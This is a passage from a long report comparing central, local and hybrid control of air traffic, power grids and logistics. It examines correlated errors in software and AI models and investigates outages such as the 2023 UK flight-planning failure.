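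Under decentralized control, each agent has its own controller, which knows little beyond that agent and its neighbors:

1. The controller that learns of the malicious agent removes it from its own records and stops sending it messages.
2. It warns its neighbors, which do the same.
3. They warn their own neighbors, and so on until the whole network has excluded the agent.

The solar panel may then have no agent to run it. To reassign it, a local controller would have to know how to run the panel and which other agent could take over, but privacy limits prevent it from seeing much of this information. Frost and Nieße suggest grouping the controllers of similar equipment, or keeping a shared list of tasks that need a new agent. They also describe a two-level design in which local controllers isolate the malicious agent and a central controller reassigns its task.

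In the simulation, the false values pushed the quality of the plan outside its normal range, and either controller was able to restore it. Neither the attack nor the response noticeably affected how long the agents took to agree. The number of messages stayed normal with the central controller but sometimes rose above the normal range with the decentralized one, as warnings spread. The extra messages matter only if the network is short of bandwidth.

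The simulation tested only excluding the malicious agent. The difference in how the controllers would reassign its task is inferred from what each controller knows. The plan recovered anyway, so this neighborhood could evidently manage without one agent, but a neighborhood that lost its only large battery might not.

The simulation also can't show which arrangement would notice an attack sooner, because both controllers used the same kind of monitoring and started at the same step. In the researchers' earlier work, monitors that each watched a single agent detected false data better than one that watched the whole network, though none was reliable without reading the contents of messages. So local control may be better at finding a malicious agent, and central control better at replacing it. The simulated attacker never took over the central controller, which could cut off any agent in the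 neighborhood.

*Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) trains voltage controllers for 13 solar generators on a 49-node model of a university's grid, with four levels of communication. Without communication, each controller must counteract changes in its own voltage, for example by supplying less reactive power when the voltage rises. If the controllers can communicate, only their combined response has to counteract these changes, so some of them can work towards other goals, such as reducing power losses.

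The paper also proves that errors in measurements or messages can push the voltages only so far off target, with a limit that depends on the size of the errors. Control should therefore get worse gradually rather than collapse. The proof covers far more cases than simulations could, but it applies to a simplified model of the grid.

### Hybrid designs

In many hybrid designs, a center sets limits and local units make their own choices within them. None of the hybrids described here beats both fully central and fully local control on every measure.

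The European flight-scheduling scheme from the previous section is one example. Each sector delays its own flights by up to 30 minutes, but no sector may make a change that creates a new overload anywhere. Within that limit, Im and colleagues have each sector minimize

own overload + κ × total overload in the other sectors

At a κ of 0, each sector considers only its own overload. At a κ of one-millionth, a sector still never accepts more overload to help the others, but if several options are equally good for it, it picks the one that is best for the other sectors. The tests covered 28 sectors around Brest in France, first with a limit of 10 aircraft per sector and then 7.

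| Scheme | Overload removed, limit of 10 | Overload removed, limit of 7 | Computing time, limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central optimizer | 100% | 88.2% | 7.9 seconds |
| Sectors that give others some weight (κ above 0) | 99.0–99.3% | 80.2–80.6% | 1.25–1.45 seconds |
| Selfish sectors (κ = 0) | 71% | 51.2% | About 2.3 seconds |
| Central first-come, first-served | 98.0% | 77.6% | 0.04 seconds |

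The shared limit alone left 29% of the overload, and adding a tiny amount of concern for other sectors removed nearly all of the rest. When capacity was tighter, the hybrid left about 1.7 times as much overload as the central optimizer. This fits the theoretical result that the price of anarchy can be high near a hard capacity limit.

With 10,000 flights across Europe, the hybrid took about one minute and the optimizer about ten. This difference may not matter much for flow management, because managers plan hours ahead.

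Neither method penalized delay, so both delayed flights far more than necessary, by an average of about 14 minutes for the hybrid and 18 for the optimizer. An extra step cut both averages to about 2.5 minutes without adding overload. The hybrid needs an accurate count of the aircraft in every sector and a fixed order in which sectors take turns. If the shared count is wrong, every sector's plan will be based on the same error.

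Metropolis II also tested a hybrid, in which a center planned the flights but drones could still avoid each other in the air. The hybrid had the fewest close encounters at every traffic density and the smallest increase in them when rogue drones were present. It also had the longest delays, which rose steeply as traffic grew.

Some of the hybrid's extra safety came from its route map rather than shared control. Its routes formed a ring road around the city center, which roughly halved peak traffic above the narrow streets. When Veytia and colleagues adjusted for this, the hybrid's safety advantage shrank. The hybrid also kept about half of the cruising space free for avoidance, which makes flying safer but leaves less room for traffic. It is therefore unclear from the study how much of the benefit came from combining central planning with local avoidance.

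In a third design, control moves between the center and the local units as conditions change. Rafy, Patari and Srivastava (2026), in *Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control*, connected small computers to a simulated local power grid, where each one controls the voltage at a site such as a solar installation. Each computer calculates how abnormal its own readings look and how badly its neighbors' voltages are disturbed. It then chooses a mode:

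- If its own readings look abnormal, it stops coordinating and follows a simple local rule.
- If closely connected neighbors are disturbed, it joins them in a temporary zone with an elected leader.
- If neighbors are disturbed and voltages are out of range or reserves are low, it hands control to the center.
- Otherwise, it usually stays in its current mode.

An abrupt change of mode could itself disturb the voltage. The computer therefore blends the old and new commands:

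output = (1 − β) × old command + β × new command

Here β rises gradually from 0 to 1. A timer also prevents the computer from switching back and forth too quickly.

The researchers tested three kinds of failure. When they disturbed the voltage data from one zone, purely central control made the voltages there swing repeatedly, while the hybrid formed a local zone and the voltages settled. When they degraded communication across several zones, the hybrid moved from neighbor-to-neighbor coordination to central control, which cut message traffic without making the grid unstable. When they fed false data to a single computer, only that computer switched to the local rule.

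The first test is good evidence that a hybrid can cope with bad data better than a center alone. The second is less reassuring because the hybrid worked only while the center could still be reached, and a widespread communication failure could easily prevent that. The design would then fall back on local control, but none of the three tests covers that case.

### Algorithms in place of people

An algorithm that stands in for a sector's controllers doesn't tire or break the agreed rule, but it also can't phone a colleague. Replacing people with algorithms could therefore make local control look better or worse than it is, and it is hard to tell which from these studies. The NASA comparison used real controllers and pilots, but it tested only normal operations.

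Local algorithms can all make the same mistake at once, as can people who follow the same AI adviser. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues note this risk for aircraft that all run one program. Machine learning can create the same problem. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) notes that researchers most commonly train reinforcement-learning agents with pooled data and let them act separately only afterwards.

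Ding and Pournaras argue for training agents locally too, but this makes learning harder. When the queue at a traffic light grows, the light's controller can't determine whether its own timing was wrong or another light released too many cars. It may learn to shorten its own queue by moving the congestion down the road. A central trainer can avoid this by estimating what would have happened if one light had acted differently.

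Agents from different developers are less likely to share a flaw, but they may not work well together. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) uses BlueSky to study this with drones from competing delivery companies, each with an independently trained program.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) tests language models as drone controllers. Without special training, the model had a high rate of near mid-air collisions. Training on human-labeled decisions reduced near-collisions among these drones and between them and drones that followed fixed rules. Another training method gave the best results among the language-model drones in one dense scenario, but it was less reliable in mixed traffic. Tests in which every drone runs the same program may therefore make local control look safer than it would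 be in mixed traffic.

These head-to-head studies don't test the most obvious failure, a center that stops working while traffic is still moving. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) comes closest, by giving every communication link a 90% chance of failing, including the link to a central learner. The centrally trained group then learned more slowly than the networked one, even in a game where the two had previously done equally well. But the study tested learning in abstract games, with no aircraft in flight when the link failed.

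The designers thought of the other failures in advance. Rafy and colleagues partly avoid this limitation by training their detector only on normal data, so it can flag a disturbance that nobody predicted. But the system still has only four response modes. A simulation would have revealed the flaw that shut down the UK's flight-planning computers in 2023 only if someone had thought to include that kind of flight plan.

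## Measurements of shared errors in software, AI models and people

As the beta-factor model showed, a backup adds much less if it tends to fail together with the main system. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two checkers, where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

chance that both err = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

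If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, both will miss 1% of faults when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, and 3.7% when ρ is 0.3. When ρ is 1, both miss the same 10%, so the second checker catches nothing that the first missed. Researchers have measured this overlap in software since the 1980s and in AI models more recently.

### Independently written programs

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the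 same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.

Every version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs, which they equated to about twenty years of unusual radar events. A version failed if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, or about one in 800. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would be expected to produce 127 such inputs. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

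Versions from both universities failed on the same inputs, so shared schooling doesn't explain the overlap. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version also failed on all of them. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, some programmers allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

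Knight and Leveson's counts imply that two versions picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with the 0.4 expected by chance. In the beta-factor model, that means only about 2% of failures came from shared causes, so the average version was still an excellent backup. But pairs differed widely. That Irvine version would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia one, and the 200 acceptance tests could not have revealed this because both versions had passed them.

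The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming. They objected to its light testing and its specification of only six pages. In their own experiment, with six versions and a 64-page specification, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

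Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail together, because two different mistakes can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published a test of whether its versions failed together. Its long specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The strongest part of the reply is a replication in which a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 versions from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

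Voting still reduces failures even when versions share errors. In the 1986 experiment, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three versions voting, about 18 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the three-version rate would have been about 0.000001. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the actual rate by a factor of about 40.

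In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs took the same geometric shortcut, drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

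Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It worked best against mistakes that only one program made. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times, each time because at least two of its three programs were wrong.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of 224 programming problems and twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2. Voting among five programs gave only 44% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and 24% if all five came from the same model. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a problem for backup planning, because a network is most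 likely to need a backup in unusual conditions.

### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even under normal conditions and even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for two firms competing for the same applicants in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021).

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. An algorithm that both firms can buy ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The recruiters and the algorithm order the two bad applicants at random. The firms take turns in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked applicant still available.

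| Who ranks the applicants | Firm 1 gets the good applicant | Firm 2 gets the good applicant | Either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own recruiter | 41% | 41% | 81% |
| Algorithm at Firm 1, recruiter at Firm 2 | 47.5% | 37.5% | 85% |
| The same algorithm at both | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both buy it, and both end up slightly worse off than before because they lose a fresh second judgment. If the first firm passes over the good applicant, a recruiter at the second firm finds that person 62.5% of the time. If the second firm uses the same algorithm, it relies on the ranking that has just failed and finds the good applicant only half the time. The firms' combined result is best when one uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter.

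Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is more general. For any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will produce this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either ranking must still be better on average than that ranking's second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm ranks less accurately.

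Most of this doesn't carry over to control rooms. Two sector controllers handle separate traffic and don't compete for the same aircraft. A more accurate shared tool would reduce the average number of errors in both sectors, but the remaining errors could happen together. The trap also disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the example, sharing it is better overall once it ranks the good applicant first more than 62.5% of the time. Even in hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit on the loss in one type of market and concludes that the risk there doesn't seem grave.

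An independent second check is also lost wherever two people use the same prediction to check a decision. If a flow manager and a controller both rely on one traffic prediction, the controller's approval of a reroute provides much less assurance than it appears to.

### How often language models are wrong together

Shared errors are easy to measure in language models because researchers can give hundreds of them the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-choice questions and of 349 models to 12,032 questions that mostly had ten choices. The models came from companies such as Google, Meta and Writer. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have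 matched 33% and 13% of the time.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

These percentages cover only cases in which both models are wrong. How often that happens matters more when one model is a backup for the other. If two forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand are both dangerously low, the second is of little use as a backup, even if they are low by different amounts.

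Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how strongly AI models' forecasting errors correlate. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about world events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models. The models might have seen some outcomes in training, but the average correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.78, when Spiro removed the questions they may have seen answered.

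Part of that correlation reflects how unpredictable the events were. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question will have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, though neither has made a mistake that better judgment would have avoided. The figure therefore overstates how much the models share a flaw. It still matters to anyone hoping that a second model would catch what the first one missed.

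A correlation can be turned into a number of independent opinions. If n estimates have an average error correlation of r, averaging them is about as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an r of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in different models' rough estimates of quantities correlate at 0.59. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The table applies the formula to 20 estimates at each correlation. The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

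| Who makes the estimates | Error correlation | Independent estimates that 20 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.1–0.3 | 3–7 |
| AI judges | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Small language models estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Three language models forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.3 |

### Is it shared thinking or just hard questions?

Two models may get the same question wrong because they are alike or because the question is hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and each of two models misses 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones. Each misses 20% overall, so an analyst who knows only that rate would expect both to be wrong on 4% of the questions. Even if their errors on any particular question are independent, both are wrong on about 7%.

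*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the question sets from Kim and colleagues, adjusting for question difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative. The objection carries extra weight because Garg and Raghavan had each co-written one of the earlier papers on the problem.

But the method estimates how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it makes them fail just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the excess correlation almost vanished. It came back as they added other companies' models.

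The cause of the overlap makes no immediate difference to someone who depends on a backup. Knight and Leveson wrote that what matters in operation is that their programs fail on the same input. But the cause does affect the choice of remedy. Buying from another developer may help if the models are too alike. If the case itself is hard, another developer's model will probably fail on it too, and the money is better spent on reserves or wider spacing.

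Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain mathematically when training more models can help. Sometimes a model gets a case wrong by chance, because training involves random choices, and another training run on the same data might get it right. In other cases, the data contain no example to learn from, so every model trained on them can make the same mistake. Suppose a dangerous weather pattern occurs on one day in 1,000. A record of 1,000 days has a 37% chance of not containing it. A record of 3,000 days lowers that chance to 5%, and one of 5,000 days lowers it to under 1%. Training more models on the original record doesn't change it. The paper tests no actual models, but the argument applies to any system that learns from examples, including a demand forecaster.

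### Whether different models help

Pairing models from different developers helps only slightly, if at all. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models from five families judge true and false claims. With one way of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from one family. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. As the formula at the start of this section shows, the rate at which both models err depends on each model's own error rate as well as the correlation, and a more independent checker may be less accurate.

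Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how much structure their written answers shared, rather than by company. They then formed groups of five models that differed most from one another. These groups gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups chosen at random.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the others often outvoted it.

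It is unclear whether better models will share more errors or fewer. Kim and colleagues found more agreement among accurate models, but Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger coding models overlapped less with those of other models. Both findings could be true, since Kim's study counted identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and Nogueira's counted failures on the same software test.

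Ron and colleagues tested the newest models named in these studies, but on only one program. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which produced the high forecasting correlations, are several generations old. Newer models' forecasting errors could be more or less correlated.

### Do people err together?

Knight and Leveson's experiment is also evidence about people, since people wrote all 27 programs. The programmers named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. A programmer with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student 3,000 miles away who had no professional experience. So people can make the same mistakes without talking to each other or sharing a teacher.

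This is still indirect evidence about network operators. Controllers in one center follow the same procedures and look at the same kind of screen, so they have more ways to err together than the programmers did. If the radar display freezes, everyone relying on it sees aircraft in the wrong places. But controllers, unlike the programmers, can catch each other's mistakes by talking, as when one questions a handoff before it causes harm. It isn't clear from the programming experiments or the forecasting figures which effect is stronger.

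If operators' errors correlated as weakly as those of human forecasters, at 0.1 to 0.3, the center in the 20-region example would need to be about 3 to 6.5 times as reliable as the operators when harm grows with the square. At the 0.77 correlation found for the three language models, it would need to be only 1.3 times as reliable. A network could therefore lose much of the benefit of distributed judgment if its operators began to copy similar AI advisers.

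Spiro looked for signs of such copying among users of the forecasting site Metaculus. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, people's forecasts moved towards those the models later produced. But they also moved towards the actual outcomes, and after accounting for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The site's combined forecasts were also much more accurate than the models, so its users had little reason to copy the models. An operator has much more reason to copy an adviser that is nearly always right.

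Human and AI errors may also overlap even when people haven't taken advice from AI. Across five topics, the models' average bias closely resembled that of human forecasters from before ChatGPT, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. With only five topics, this similarity could easily be chance. If the similarity is real, a person checking an AI system would be a less independent backup than a system with a different history.

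### What this means for grid and airspace software

The correlations for language models are not estimates for a grid operator's forecasting software. Language models learn from much of the same public text, while a wind-power forecaster may learn from the records of particular turbines, so its errors could be more specific to those turbines. But two wind forecasters that start from the same weather forecast will both be wrong if a storm front arrives three hours earlier than predicted.

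Optimization software is different because other programs can check much of its work. For example, a separate program can calculate whether a dispatch plan would push any power line over its limit, regardless of how the optimizer found the plan. But if the limit in the database is wrong, both programs will use the wrong number. Shared inputs and assumptions are therefore probably a bigger danger for such software than shared reasoning.

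Errors overlap more in unusual cases, and of these findings, this is the most likely to apply to airspace, power grids and logistics. Nogueira and colleagues measured it in software, and the proof by Cohen and colleagues gives a reason to expect the same of anything that learns from past data. An average correlation measured on ordinary days could therefore make a backup look more reliable than it will be in a crisis.

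A grid operator can look for shared errors by running both forecasting systems on the same past days and counting how often both were badly wrong on the worst days. This test can't rule out shared errors at the level that safety requires. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence for extremely reliable systems. The FAA's standard for critical aircraft systems allows at most one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

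Designers can also use a second system to detect errors instead of outvoting them. Knight and Leveson describe railway software around Gothenburg, Sweden, in which two separately written programs controlled the signals. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. This design puts safety ahead of service, and it stops every error except those that both programs make.

Trains can wait at a red signal, but aircraft in flight and a grid under load can't. The Airbus A310 also had two programs controlling its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they kept disagreeing. That was safe because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. A control center that switches off two disagreeing planning systems would likewise need people who can run the traffic without them.

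## Investigations of failures in central systems

On August 28, 2023, a single flight plan stopped automatic flight-plan processing for UK airspace for almost six hours. NATS, the company that controls en-route traffic over the UK, wrote a detailed report on its own failure. A panel of outside experts wrote another, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

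### How one flight plan stopped the system

Before a flight, the airline files a plan that lists points along the route. EUROCONTROL, which manages traffic flow across Europe, adds more points and sends both the original plan and the longer list to each country on the route. In the UK, a program picks out the part of the route in UK airspace and passes it to the system that supplies data to controllers' screens.

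The plan that caused the failure was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it complied with international rules. The Civil Aviation Authority panel describes what the program did with it:

1. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point in the longer list. EUROCONTROL had added the first two candidates, so they weren't in the original plan, and the program rejected them.
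3. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, so the program accepted it. But in that plan DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached the UK.
4. The aircraft now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. Because this is impossible, the program disconnected itself to avoid sending false data to controllers.
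5. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same.

Both systems were off within about 20 seconds. They had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The backup could therefore protect against a broken machine or a cut cable, but not against a software error. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly meant for such physical faults. Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the design should not have allowed the backup to receive a plan that had just stopped the main system.

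NATS argues that nobody could reasonably have predicted the failure, because it required six conditions at once and the program had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without meeting that combination. But if such plans turn up at random, 15 million successes rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 5 million. At the 7,536 flights forecast for that day, the record is therefore consistent with a shutdown about every 22 months.

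The program had also changed during those years. NATS's design document had described how to handle duplicate codes, but Frequentis Comsoft's programmers missed that part. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the 2018 version had contained a different check, which would have sent the problem plan to a person and let the system keep processing the rest. The manufacturer left this check out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS hadn't known it existed. So some of the 15 million successfully processed plans had gone through a version that could have handled the problem plan without failing.

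### Why safety held while service collapsed

The Civil Aviation Authority panel found no reports of safety incidents in the air directly caused by the failure. The program had stopped instead of passing on a false route, and the system behind the controllers' screens already held flight plans for the next four hours. Controllers still had radar and radio, which are separate systems.

The stored plans soon became less reliable because aircraft kept changing their routes, speeds and heights. If an aircraft calls a controller who has no plan for it, the controller has to enter its details while keeping other aircraft apart. Staff therefore entered updates by hand, starting with flights already in the air. They had seven terminals and could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with about 800 in a normal busy hour.

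Flow managers then reduced traffic to what the typists could handle. NATS estimates that the first limit allowed about 75% of expected traffic, which implies about 480 flights an hour. The other percentages in the table are based on that figure.

| Local time | Limit on flights per hour | Share of expected traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 to 11:00 | None | 100% |
| From 11:00 | 360 | 75% |
| From 12:30 | 60 | About 12% |
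| From 13:00 | 30 | About 6% |
| From 15:24 | Gradually eased, ended at 18:03 | Rising |

Actual traffic was heavier than these limits suggest. The limits didn't apply to flights from outside Europe and its neighboring regions, and staff exempted another 365 flights that they judged they could handle safely. Over the whole day, 5,592 flights used UK airspace, or 74% of the number forecast.

So safety depended on a program that stopped when it detected an impossible result, and on people who had about two and a half hours to reduce traffic. A fault that erased the stored plans or cut off the radios would have left them much less time.

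The finding that safety was maintained also applies only to aircraft. NATS acknowledges that restricting flights moves some of the risk to the ground. The Civil Aviation Authority panel heard of passengers whose medication was in suitcases they couldn't reach. A disabled woman in Portugal had booked a wheelchair, but airline staff repeatedly refused to give it to her because her flight wasn't ready to board. She reached the UK after two days of waiting, in considerable pain, and had not fully recovered several months later.

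### What delayed the recovery

Restarting the program didn't help, because it received the same flight plan each time. Flight plans arrive through a message switch, which keeps each message until the program confirms that it has processed it. The program shut down before it could confirm this one, so the switch sent it again at every reconnection.

Engineers had set up a separate queue to hold new messages and believed that nothing was reaching the program. According to NATS, this belief led them to rule out a single bad flight plan as the cause and look for a more complex fault.

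Staff also called for help one level at a time. The engineers on site each covered 50 to 60 systems. It was a public holiday, so the specialist was on call at home and first tried to help remotely. The specialist agreed to come in at 10:12, but traffic delayed their arrival until 11:47. Staff contacted NATS's own design expert at 11:53 and the manufacturer at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer's engineers understood how the switch and the program worked together and found a solution within about 20 minutes. After further repairs, tests and a login problem, automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

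NATS calculates that if the specialist had not had to travel, engineers would probably have had the solution by 11:23, still too late to avoid the first restrictions. Automatic processing would then have resumed at about 12:52, just before the limit fell to 30 flights an hour. Earlier calls to the manufacturer could have saved more time, but there was nobody in charge of the whole incident to insist on them.

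The restored program processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes. Airlines took much longer to recover. Some airports had learned of the failure from the news, and nobody could say how long the repair would take, so airlines had canceled flights that the restored system could have handled. At 20:30, controllers expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick instead of about 20. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and replacement flights were full. Some passengers did not get home until the following weekend.

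### What the panel recommended

The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers. Airlines canceled flights for about 300,000 of them, and about 95,000 had delays of more than three hours. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, and airlines paid most of it. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million, roughly 2% of the total cost, for missing its delay targets.

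Many of the panel's 34 recommendations concern the treatment of passengers. The panel also concluded that the program should have set the problem plan aside and continued. NATS had argued that shutting down was safest because the program couldn't determine whether one plan or many were faulty, and because later messages often amend earlier ones, so skipping one could leave controllers with wrong information. But the 2018 version of the program could have set this plan aside, which supports the panel's view.

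The panel also asked NATS to review how it tests software and when its backups should run different software from the main system. NATS already does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It told the panel that cost was the main obstacle to doing the same elsewhere, and neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any other air traffic provider that did so for flight plans.

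NATS estimated that a backup of about 200 extra typists, costing £10.75 million a year, could do 80% of the program's work during the busiest seven months. Even if they prevented the entire cost of each failure, they would pay for themselves only if failures like this one happened at least once every seven to nine years. They would actually prevent only part of that cost, and NATS expected so much typing to introduce dangerous errors. The panel agreed that a manual fallback on this scale wasn't justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

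It suggested having specialist engineers on site at the busiest times and having airlines, airports and NATS rehearse major failures together. It also suggested that the regulator strengthen NATS's financial incentives and consider lost capacity when choosing which systems to audit. The regulator had not audited the changes to this program, largely because it correctly judged that a failure was unlikely to endanger aircraft, so the risk to service was not examined.

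### Two nationwide stops in the United States

Seven months earlier, the US system for Notices to Air Missions (NOTAMs), which warn pilots of problems such as closed runways and broken navigation aids, had failed. Nolen (2023), in *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration*, told the Senate that contractors had accidentally deleted files while fixing the synchronization between the main database and a backup.

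The FAA had three backup databases in two cities. Engineers switched to a backup overnight, but problems continued and they had to rebuild the databases. The failure spread to other services that relied on the same notices. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration’s (FAA’s) Troubled NOTAM System Has Been on Congress’s Radar* lists the FAA's flight service for pilots and commercial flight-planning tools among them.

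Pilots can also get notices by calling a control tower, an airport or a flight service station. The FAA received no reports of effects on flights overnight, but as the morning rush approached, Nolen halted all departures from about 7:15 to 9:07. Schaper (2023) reported for NPR that airlines canceled more than 1,300 flights and delayed nearly 11,000. A fallback that is good enough overnight may therefore be useless during the morning rush, and an operator that tests it only in quiet hours won't find out.

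The FAA then added a delay before changes to one database reach a backup, so engineers have time to catch bad data. It also began requiring at least two people for any work on the database.

The FAA later reviewed its 138 air traffic control systems and rated 51 as unsustainable and another 54 as potentially unsustainable, according to the aviation magazine Flying. The agency moved the NOTAM system to the cloud in April 2026, but in November another shared component, the network that connects air traffic facilities, failed and led to the nationwide halt described in the first section.

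The Irish Times' *US air travel slowly recovers after longest nationwide shutdown since 2001* (2026) reports that the transport secretary said a contractor triggered the failure by installing at least one new router at a remote site. Airlines canceled nearly 10,000 flights and delayed more than 7,000. Departures resumed the same night. Scripps News' *FAA says air travel is safe as airlines clear backlog from* (2026) reports that officials expected schedules to recover fully by Sunday, two days later. These are early accounts, and a full investigation could change the explanation.

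### Logistics: one attack and one faulty update

On June 27, 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, distributed in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, spread around the world and destroyed data on the computers it reached. The journalist Andy Greenberg reconstructed the attack on the shipping company Maersk for *Wired* in 2018. A Maersk office in Odessa had installed the program on one computer, and from there NotPetya spread through the company's global network by exploiting a flaw in Windows and stealing passwords. It disrupted 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals, where trucks queued outside gates that could no longer process them.

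Maersk had about 150 servers that controlled who could use its network. Each kept a copy of the others' data, so any of them could replace a failed one. The NotPetya malware wiped nearly all of them at about the same time. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline, and staff carried its data to Britain by hand.

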